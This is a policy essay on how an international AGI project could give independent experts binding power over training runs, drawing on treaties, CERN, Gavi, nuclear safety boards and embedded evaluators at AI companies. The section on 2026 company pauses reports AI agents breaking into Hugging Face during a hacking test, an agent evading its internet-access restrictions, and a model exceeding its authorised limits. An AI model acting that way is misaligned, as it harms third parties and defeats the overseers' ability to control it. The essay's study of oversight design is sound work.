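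*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a set amount of computing. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. These institutes employ technical specialists, but the British and American ones belong to their governments, which can give them instructions. Experts would therefore have the power to pause development, but not the independence from government that matters for a consortium's board.

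Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposes a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. The laboratories would build AI systems to defend people against rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. He warns that a government may attach conditions to its funding and use the results for military or economic dominance, or against political opponents at home. He therefore wants democracies to negotiate the funding together and rule out those uses. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and some of the money.

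Former ministers or lawyers could run an independent laboratory, so independence does not guarantee that experts have the vote. Bengio also relies on the other laboratories having comparably strong systems to respond with if one accidentally creates a rogue AI, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants to prevent the dangerous run. In a network like Bengio's, a veto at one laboratory would not stop another from attempting the same run unless the umbrella organisation's standards were binding on all of them. In his opinion piece *For true AI governance*, Bengio asks for oversight by a national regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community, so technical experts would be only one group among the overseers.

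*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out conditions for dealing with the risk that AI causes human extinction, and policies to enforce them. The plan aims for a response that would last at least 20 years and be coordinated among countries rather than imposed by one. A treaty run by state delegates could meet both aims, so neither requires giving experts a vote.

Two other drafts are closer to the delegate model. Under *Article III* of a proposed treaty on superintelligence, a conference of all member states sets overall policy and elects the executive council, and a technical secretariat is a separate body. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a council for the main political decisions, a commission for scientific advice and a laboratory for joint research. So the detailed case for an expert board with binding votes comes mainly from a plan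 for one country.

### Binding a government in advance

One argument for a binding vote is that it could hold a government to its own early caution, even if experts are no wiser than governments. A government may intend to be careful when the project begins. Two years later, its engineers might report an ambiguous test result in the same week that its intelligence service reports a rival close behind. The rival doesn't make the result less worrying, but it gives the government more to lose by stopping, so the government might let the run continue. If it could foresee this at the start, it might choose to give the decision to people it could not easily overrule. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the same temptation, and fears that a project with inconclusive tests would tolerate some risk of catastrophe to avoid being overtaken.

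Taking the rival into account is sometimes reasonable. If a less careful country really is about to build the same system, pausing may only change who causes a disaster, not prevent it. A prior commitment helps most when the fear is exaggerated, or when each side is hurrying only because the other is.

Governments have exaggerated such fears before. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less careful than it should have been. For example, the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere when it tested the first bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping the office that tracks rivals strictly separate from the teams building AGI, so that the builders could not use an inflated threat to justify going faster.

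The commitment also has to last. The 20 years ControlAI has in mind would include five US presidential elections, and the government that set up the board could not promise that its successors would respect the commitment. A treaty would be harder for them to undo than a law. But governments would be less willing to accept a commitment that is very hard to undo, and a board that refused every large run for several years would give its members a strong reason to build AGI somewhere else.

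### The company pauses of 2026

No government has tried this, so the nearest evidence comes from AI companies, which have made safety promises under heavy competition.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. In an early version, Anthropic wrote that showing a model was safe might require research breakthroughs, and that this implied a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities got ahead of the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even before 2026, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company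 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is what we would expect from the commitment argument. Anthropic had written the promise itself, so it could change the promise when keeping it became a burden. An outside board with a binding vote might have prevented the change, although a company determined to continue might have removed the board.

Yet Anthropic did pause some work six months later, even though dropping the promise had made a pause optional. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

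OpenAI stopped more work, although no outside board held a veto over it. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's promise to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Reuters later relayed a Wall Street Journal report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay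 within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

So a company in a close race can stop without an outside veto, but it is much less certain that it will stop early enough. OpenAI paused training after its agents had already attacked a real company or escaped a restriction. The checkpoints in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan are supposed to work before that point, when the evidence is still unclear and stopping is hardest to justify. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for internal judgement, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. But the model was finished by then, and her board would also have voted on whether to train it and whether to use it inside the company.

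OpenAI also decided for itself when its largest run could go ahead, and promised to resume the other training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Outside experts might have agreed with all of these decisions. But OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that no single laboratory, company or special interest group should decide how fast AI advances, and that the choice belongs to democratic processes. This argument supports taking the decision away from companies, but governments could use it equally well against a board of unelected scientists.

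Outside pressure may also explain why OpenAI acted when it did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Customers, journalists and the victim were all watching OpenAI's response. A consortium that trained its models in isolated, classified data centres would have far fewer outsiders able to notice a problem, so it would depend much more on insiders with the authority to stop a run.

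## Mixed boards and separate safety directorates

Only governments can enforce a rule about sharing weights or admitting members, but they have no special ability to judge a safety case. A middle position therefore lets state delegates control the budget, the membership and the general direction, while experts hold either some of the board's seats or a narrow power to stop dangerous work. Both versions give experts more power than the advisory boards in the Brussels plan would.

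### Five seats out of twenty

Suppose a consortium's board has 15 state delegates and five independent experts, each with one vote, and starting a training run requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. A motion then needs 14 of the 20 votes, so any seven members can block it by voting no or abstaining. If all five experts think a run is unsafe, they need two delegates to join them to block it. A stricter rule would also require the consent of a majority of the experts, which would let three experts block a run alone.

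| Rule | Delegates needed if all five experts object | Delegates needed if all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only advise | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Experts vote | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Experts vote, and most of them must consent | The run cannot start | 9 of 15 |

Voting experts therefore have more influence than a quarter of the seats suggests. When they all think a run is dangerous, it goes ahead only if at least 14 of the 15 governments vote to overrule them. To block a run on their own under the plain two-thirds rule, the experts would need eight seats alongside the 15 delegates, and all eight would have to vote against it.

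These figures assume that governments have equal votes, but Forethought's draft treaty gives them unequal votes. If the project's founders gave a quarter of the votes to experts and reduced everyone else's share in proportion, the American share would fall from 52% to 39%. The United States would then need support from other voters to start a training run, which gives the other members a good reason to want experts to have votes and the United States a good reason to oppose it.

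The consent rule is stronger, but it also makes each expert more important. If the experts split three to two against a run, a government that wants it needs to change only one expert's mind.

Neither rule helps the experts much once training has begun. A motion to halt a run also needs 14 votes, so the five experts would have to persuade nine delegates. One remedy is to let approvals expire. If each approval covered 30 days of training, three experts could stop a run by refusing to renew it. But the board would have to vote every month, and experts could hold up a safe run to get something else, such as a larger research budget. Limiting the consent rule to checkpoints would at least prevent its use on unrelated business, such as admitting a new state.

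### CERN, Gavi and the High Authority

CERN is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory, but its scientists have less formal power than either version of the middle position would give them. Each country's two delegates share one vote on the Council, which decides most matters by a simple majority of states but tries to get close to unanimity. A separate Scientific Policy Committee advises the Council on research priorities and senior appointments, but its members have no vote. The Council appoints eminent scientists to the committee for three-year terms, on the committee's own recommendation, and some have come from outside the member states.

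CERN handled a question about catastrophic risk largely in house. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create black holes or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. CERN commissioned a panel of scientists, which reported in 2003, and then a second panel of five physicists, most of whom worked in its theory division. Both panels concluded that the collisions were safe, and the Scientific Policy Committee reviewed and endorsed the second report.

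No outside body had to approve the start of the Large Hadron Collider. That was tolerable because the physicists had evidence that did not depend on CERN. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm. There is no similar natural evidence about AGI, so a panel of the consortium's own staff would be much less reassuring.

Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for lower-income countries, divides its votes more like a board with reserved seats. After merging two earlier boards in 2008, it adopted a board with 27 votes. Donor and recipient governments had ten, and eight went to the World Health Organization, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, vaccine manufacturers, research institutes and civil society. The other nine belonged to unaffiliated members, who sat as individuals. Gavi's statutes ask the board to seek consensus and fall back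 on a two-thirds majority. If everyone votes, that is 18 votes, the same number held by the government and organization representatives, so the nine unaffiliated members are one vote short of being able to block a decision alone.

Gavi shows that governments will put public money into a body where they hold a minority of the votes and a third of the board answers to no constituency. It provides much less evidence about expert judgement, because Gavi looks for unaffiliated members with skills in fields such as investment, auditing and fundraising, and they do not decide whether a vaccine is safe. The World Health Organization and national regulators do that before Gavi pays for it. An AGI consortium would have no such regulator to rely on, so its independent members would have to judge the safety case themselves or find someone else to do it. Gavi also gives votes to manufacturers, and a consortium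 that copied this would give votes to AI companies.

The European Coal and Steel Community gave independent members far more power. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it by treaty in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under common rules, and a nine-member High Authority ran it. Under Article 9, the members could neither seek nor take instructions from any government, and the governments promised not to try to influence them. They decided by majority, and their decisions bound companies directly. They also had their own income from a levy on coal and steel production, which they could set at up to 1% of its average value without asking the governments.

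This is almost the reverse of the middle position, since independent people steered and governments could stop them. The High Authority needed the assent of a council of ministers for some decisions. When unsold coal piled up in the late 1950s, it wanted to declare a crisis and impose production quotas, and in 1959 the ministers refused. The ban on instructions protected the nine members' votes, but it did not help when a decision also needed the governments' agreement. A consortium that copied the High Authority would have to make sure its board could halt a training run without anyone else's assent.

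Coal and steel were also old industries whose dangers everyone understood, and the High Authority could correct a bad quota the following year. Its levy would be hard to copy for a whole AGI project, because the Brussels laboratory would cost at least €10 billion a year, and a 1% levy could raise that only from an industry with annual sales of at least €1 trillion. A levy might more plausibly pay for a safety directorate alone. If the directorate cost €100 million a year, a 1% levy would need to cover €10 billion in annual sales, perhaps of computing time in the member states.

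### What a directorate adds

A full-time safety directorate can act much faster than a board that, like CERN's Council, meets about four times a year. If a model in training gets around its network restrictions during a test on Tuesday, the directorate's staff can read the logs that afternoon, repeat the test on Wednesday and stop the run on Thursday. A board member might first hear about it in an emergency call.

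Whether this works depends largely on whom the head of the directorate reports to. Under CERN's instructions for serious accidents, the laboratory's director general decides within three working days whether an accident counts as major, and appoints the group that investigates it. The group has ten days to report, and the director general then convenes the board that reviews its findings. This is reasonable for a fire or a chemical leak. But the director of an AGI project, who wants the next model finished, could classify the network incident as minor, and there would be no investigation. The directorate's head would need to report to the consortium's board, or only to its independent members, and be able to send them findings without the director's approval.

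Daily access also has a drawback, because people who share an office with the engineers for years may come to see the project as theirs, and some will want jobs on the teams they inspect. An independent board member who visits every three months knows less but may find it easier to say no. This is an argument for having both a directorate and independent members. The directorate would halt the run, and independent members with no stake in its work would decide whether the halt was justified, subject to whatever override the governments had agreed.

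### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest equivalent to a safety directorate in today's AI industry is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

The argument for them also supports daily access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to mainly test finished models, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, because those failures arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also cannot learn from them how a company monitors its systems or responds when one misbehaves.

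Anthropic has gone further so far. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

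Anthropic compared METR's presence to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is generous, because a bank cannot turn its examiners away, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic still requires approval for evaluators on the lowest of its three access tiers, and METR is the only evaluator on the highest.

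A separate METR project, which began before the embedded programme, shows how hard it would be for outsiders to check a directorate's work. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with researchers to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A consortium could show the full evidence to its delegates, but it would have the same reasons to keep it from the public.

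METR also disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's models might have crossed its early warning threshold, which would matter a great deal if evaluators had a veto. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Nothing had to stop as a result. In a consortium whose rules halted work at such a threshold, the decision to stop would depend on who had the authority to say that a model had crossed it.

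OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

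OpenAI restricts its outside assessors more tightly than Anthropic does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve assessment team members and choose which staff they speak to. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A critic interviewed in that report said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors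 but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's September promise.

A formal right to talk to the safety directorate is of little use if employees are afraid to exercise it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, which appears in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A consortium could avoid such disputes by writing into its treaty that any employee may talk to the safety directorate without permission.

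Some evaluators also depend on the companies commercially. In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of overlap in an open letter.

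Even the best of these arrangements falls short of a directorate with a veto. The announced terms cover what evaluators can see and publish, but none lets them stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions.

The teams are also small. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A directorate that had to approve every checkpoint would face this problem all year.

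### Safety through ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different approach, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies, probably in the United States, would build AGI, and investors from all over the world could buy shares. Ideally, independent non-profits with a mission to benefit humanity would hold a significant portion. They would vote as shareholders, so nobody would have to negotiate a treaty to give them board seats. Bostrom's reasons are mostly practical. Property law already exists and is fairly robust, while a new international body might take years to set up and then be too slow to compete.

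The non-profits' influence would depend on which shares they held. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, each class would carry a billion votes, so non-profits that bought a fifth of the one-vote shares would have only a tenth of the total. With a single class of shares, a blocking third of a company worth $1 trillion would cost more than $300 billion. The founders could instead give non-profits some high-vote shares at the start, but they would be giving up control that other investors would pay a great deal for.

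Shareholders are also badly placed to stop a training run. They mainly elect directors, usually once a year, and a charity that owns shares has no special access to the engineers' tests. Bostrom leaves the power to shut down unsafe development with the government of the country where the company is based. Under his model, foreign governments could own part of the company and still have to rely on the US government to halt a dangerous run.

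## How independent experts would be chosen

Independent members help only if they can understand a safety case and owe nothing to the governments or companies that want it approved. A consortium's founders would have to decide who sets the qualifications for an expert seat, who nominates candidates, who appoints them, how long they serve and who checks for conflicts of interest. Several existing bodies have rules on these points, but their experts only advise or report, and governments would probably fight much harder over seats with a veto.

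### What counts as an expert

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of "technical experts qualified to assess AI risk". That could describe a machine-learning professor, a computer-security engineer or a specialist in reactor accidents. The proposal borrows from the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which also has a short qualification. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, its members must be US citizens and "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" with competence relevant to the board's work. This is enough for nuclear safety because engineers have run reactors and studied their accidents for decades, so they roughly agree on who is good at it.

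No licence or examination shows that someone can judge a safety case for a very capable AI model, and nobody has judged one for AGI. The most relevant experience comes from working at a few companies, which keep much of their work secret. Published papers are poor evidence of this ability, since a researcher can publish for years on image recognition without considering whether a model might deceive its testers.

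Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how far ordinary AI expertise overlaps with knowledge of safety research. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. In total, 111 people responded, about one in ten.

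The respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63% of respondents, and 70% of academics, had never heard of it or knew only the name. The overall figure for scalable oversight, methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, was 58%. In the abstract, 21% is given as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results it is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

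People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and the survey results fit both explanations. Some respondents read a short passage about AI risk during the survey and hardly changed their views, which is slight evidence against Field's explanation.

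The sample is also small and may not be typical, since people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Field's percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean only eight safety researchers, so any comparison between them and everyone else is very uncertain. A vocabulary test is also an imperfect measure of understanding. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, although most of them didn't know the technical name for the reason.

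Even so, the definition of an expert would affect how often a board refused a training run. If a consortium required only that experts be published machine-learning researchers, and drew five at random from academics like those in Field's survey, there would be about a one in six chance that none of them knew more about instrumental convergence than its name. If it required people who know the safety literature well, the board would probably be much more worried. A government that wants fast approvals could therefore make them somewhat more likely by influencing how an expert is defined.

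Writing a separate qualification for each seat would partly solve the problem of deciding who counts as an expert. A board might have one seat for someone who has tested frontier models, one for a computer-security specialist, and one for someone who has approved safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Checking whether a candidate has done one of these jobs is much easier than checking whether they are an expert on AGI.

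### Nomination by states

Existing bodies divide the power to nominate and appoint in quite different ways:

| Body | Who puts names forward | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (five members) | The President, who can consult a list kept by the National Academy of Sciences | The President, if the Senate consents |
| US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (11 members) | The National Academy of Sciences | The President |
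| UN scientific panel on AI (40 members) | The Secretary-General, after an open call | The General Assembly |
| Scientific panel under the EU's AI Act | Experts apply | The European Commission |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations | The same governments and organisations |

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the science of AI risk. For its first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to the advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report have the final say over its content. A government that sends a poor nominee therefore does little damage on the panel, but could do much more on a board that votes on training runs.

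The evidence is better for the UN human rights treaty bodies, the committees that monitor whether states comply with human rights treaties. The states that have joined a treaty nominate and elect its committee's members, who serve in a personal capacity. According to ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights defenders, the treaties require recognised competence in human rights and qualities such as "high moral standing" or "acknowledged impartiality". Governments can fit a wide range of candidates into that description.

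*Electing the Experts* (Carraro, 2019) examined whether people chosen this way have the expertise and independence the job requires. Carraro used an original survey and 40 semi-structured interviews to study the formal rules and informal dealings behind appointments. She found that the committees' overall level of independent expertise was surprisingly high for such a political process.

Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*, Carraro's shorter account of her research, describes the politics of choosing members. The British government advertises vacancies in major newspapers, but other governments reveal much less about how they pick candidates, and some nominate people close to them. States then bargain with each other over the election. Carraro thinks the committees still work fairly well, largely because they decide by consensus, which lets the other members filter out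 a biased member's contributions.

Carraro's example is Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador who chaired the UN Human Rights Committee. In October 2018, as the committee adopted its comment on the right to life, he made anti-abortion statements that contradicted some of the text. She infers that the need for consensus had kept his views out of the comment.

This should reassure a consortium only a little, because Carraro's favourable conclusion rests largely on the judgement of people involved in the system, who may be inclined to favour it. Consensus also filters out bias most easily when a committee drafts a text together, whereas a checkpoint vote is yes or no, and nobody can edit out a bad one. On a five-member board that needs four votes to proceed, if one member always votes as a government wants and that government wants to proceed, the engineers need only three of the other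 four votes. With two such members, they need only two of the other three. Choosing members poorly also makes it harder to keep them independent after appointment.

Other observers are less satisfied with how states choose experts. Geneva Academy's *Promoting Quality, Independent and Diverse Treaty Body Membership* looked at the 172 experts on the ten treaty bodies and raised questions about their expertise, independence and diversity. States also nominate and elect the judges of the International Criminal Court. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Raising the Bar* examined how ten states choose nominees for the court and drew on interviews with dozens of current and former judges and staff. It found that states too often rely more on personal connections than on merit, and that countries and regional blocs trade votes.

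In 2011, the court's member states added a check by setting up a committee to interview and assess the nominees. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Who Picks the Judges?* reports that in one election the committee rated half of the 12 candidates "particularly well qualified". The assessments help governments choose, but do not decide the election. A consortium could go further and bar states from electing anyone whom the committee had judged unqualified. It would then have to stop governments from filling the committee with their friends. *Raising the Bar* concluded that even the court's purely advisory committee had not performed as it should.

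Governments may have some reason to choose good candidates without being forced to. OMCT's *Summary report TB-Net Amnesty International event on treaty body elections* notes that states reported finding nominees chosen through an open, merit-based process easier to promote to other governments. Their experience also suggested that such nominees were more likely to win. These states were attending an event on improving elections, so their view may not apply to governments that see a seat mainly as a favour to a loyal official.

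### Lists from scientific academies

If a scientific academy chooses the candidates, foreign ministries have less control over who is appointed. How much less depends on whether the appointing authority must choose from the academy's list, and two American boards differ on this point.

Since 2019, the law on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has required the President to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to keep a list of people qualified to serve on the Board. The list is only meant to "assist" the President, who can nominate someone not on it. The Senate must confirm the nominee, and no more than three of the five members may belong to the same political party. If the President has not named a successor within 180 days of the end of a member's term, he must send the Senate's armed services committee an explanation and a plan, but he does not have to name anyone.

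The academy has much more power over appointments to the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which reviews the Energy Department's work on nuclear waste. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* required the academy to nominate at least 22 people when the board was founded, and requires it to nominate at least two for each vacancy. The President must choose from those nominees.

A consortium that wanted academies to matter would need the second rule, and it would have to decide which academies to ask. France would be unlikely to accept a list drawn up only in Washington. If each member state's academy filled one seat, a government with influence over its academy could pick the expert almost as easily as before. The treaty could instead require each candidate to appear on the lists of academies from at least three member countries, so that a government would need three compliant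 academies to get a loyalist onto the board.

Academies have a weakness too, because they tend to honour long and distinguished careers. Research on the safety of frontier models is young, and many of the people who do it work for companies or small non-profits. An academy might choose an eminent computer scientist who has never tested a large language model. Setting separate qualifications for each seat would help, as would requiring academies to consider outside applications.

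A cap on members from any one country would be the equivalent of the party limit. Allowing no more than two Americans on a nine-member board would stop the United States from filling it with its own citizens, but might exclude some of the best-qualified people. Like the party limit, the cap is easier to satisfy than it looks, because a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California and hopes to return there would still count as Canadian.

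### Members who choose their successors

If sitting members choose their successors, governments lose most of their power over the board after making the first appointments. The Brussels plan comes close to this for its Mission Alignment Board, though the delegates would still have to confirm each choice. Petropoulos and colleagues would also stagger members' departures to preserve institutional knowledge and avoid abrupt changes.

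The plan doesn't specify whether each departing member proposes a successor or the whole board proposes successors together, and over time the two methods could produce very different boards. Suppose three of five members think current safety cases are too weak and two think they are adequate. If the board chooses by majority, the three can replace the other two, as they leave, with people who agree with the majority, making the board unanimous. If each member names their own successor, the three-to-two split could last for decades, even if the evidence about AI safety changes completely.

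Both versions give a lot of power to the people who choose the first members. Under the Brussels plan, the delegates would choose them. A government that wanted a compliant board would only have to succeed once, at the start, whereas under state nomination it would have to keep succeeding. Later governments would also find it harder to spoil a good first board.

Letting members choose their own successors would be difficult to defend for a board with a veto. An advisory board that becomes a closed circle loses influence, and governments can ignore it, but a board with a veto would keep its power even if its reputation suffered. The delegates' right to reject a proposed successor limits this risk, but if they used it often, they would in effect be choosing the members themselves.

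### Approval by a supermajority of states

A consortium could also choose its experts by supermajority vote, as the Brussels plan does when approving delegates. With nine founding states and a two-thirds rule, a candidate would need six votes. A government could still nominate a friend, but five other governments would have to agree.

Who could block a candidate depends on whether states vote equally. If each founding state had one vote, any four could block a candidate, but under the voting shares in Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could block any candidate by itself.

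The UN's new panel on AI shows how governments behave when they vote on a list of experts. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel's main job is to write an annual assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Its members elect two co-chairs, and the General Assembly required one to come from a developed country.

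An open call for the UN's scientific panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies, including UNESCO, reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, about one in 65. They came from many regions, with two each from Germany and the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

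The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer quotes an American complaint about the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members. So the government that would matter most to many AGI consortia objected to a panel that only writes reports, even though two of the panel's members were American.

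Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia nominated, who, it said, had close links to Russian state institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not vote against this expert without voting against the other 39.

Separate votes on each name would have let Ukraine object to one person, but they would also have let any government campaign against an expert over their nationality or published opinions. A single list may be the better choice for 40 advisers, since one doubtful member has little influence. On a board of five or nine with a veto, each member has enough influence to justify a separate vote.

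The Assembly's vote also shows why a treaty has to specify whether a supermajority is counted from votes cast or from all members. The 117 votes in favour were 98% of the votes cast for or against, but only 61% of the UN's 193 members, because 72 states did not take part. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members, or 129 votes, the panel would not have been appointed.

A supermajority rule keeps out obvious loyalists, but it may also keep out people with strong opinions. Four governments that want to develop AGI quickly could refuse a researcher who had called for a pause, and four cautious ones could refuse a researcher who had dismissed the risks. The people approved might be widely respected, or they might never have said anything in public about AGI. Combining methods would reduce this problem. Academies could propose three names for each seat, and if the states had not approved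 any of them within 90 days, the academies' first choice would take the seat. Governments could then reject a bad candidate but could not keep the seat empty by rejecting everyone.

### How long they serve

Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board serve five-year terms. The first five members had terms of one to five years, so that one seat would open each year. A member can normally serve only one full term, but someone whom the Senate confirmed more than two years into a term may serve a second. Nobody can serve a third. A member who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the President.

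The terms of the UN panel's 40 members all end on the same day, 11 February 2029. A consortium that copied this would let whichever governments were in power at the time replace all its experts at once, perhaps just before an important training run.

The right term length may depend on who appoints the expert. *Experts’ active representation in the UN treaty bodies* (2025) examined the committee that monitors the UN convention against torture, whose members are nominated and elected by states. The longer an expert had served, the less critical the committee's reports on that expert's home country were. The article contrasts this with research on paid experts selected by an international organisation, who become more independent of states as they serve longer. If both findings hold for AI, a consortium should give state nominees short terms and could give longer ones to experts the project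 hires. However, the evidence on torture experts comes from one committee and may partly reflect which experts governments renominated.

### Ties to AI companies

Under American law, members of the nuclear safety board may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with them. This is workable because one department runs the facilities, and the board can identify that department's contractors. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires members of the Act's scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must publish a declaration of interests, and the Commission's AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts of interest.

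The UN panel draws its members more widely. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, lists their backgrounds as academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. Members are supposed to act independently of all these groups. That can be enough for a panel that summarises research, because readers can check its conclusions against the papers it cites. Outsiders could not check a board's vote on a classified safety case in the same way, so the board members' ties would matter more.

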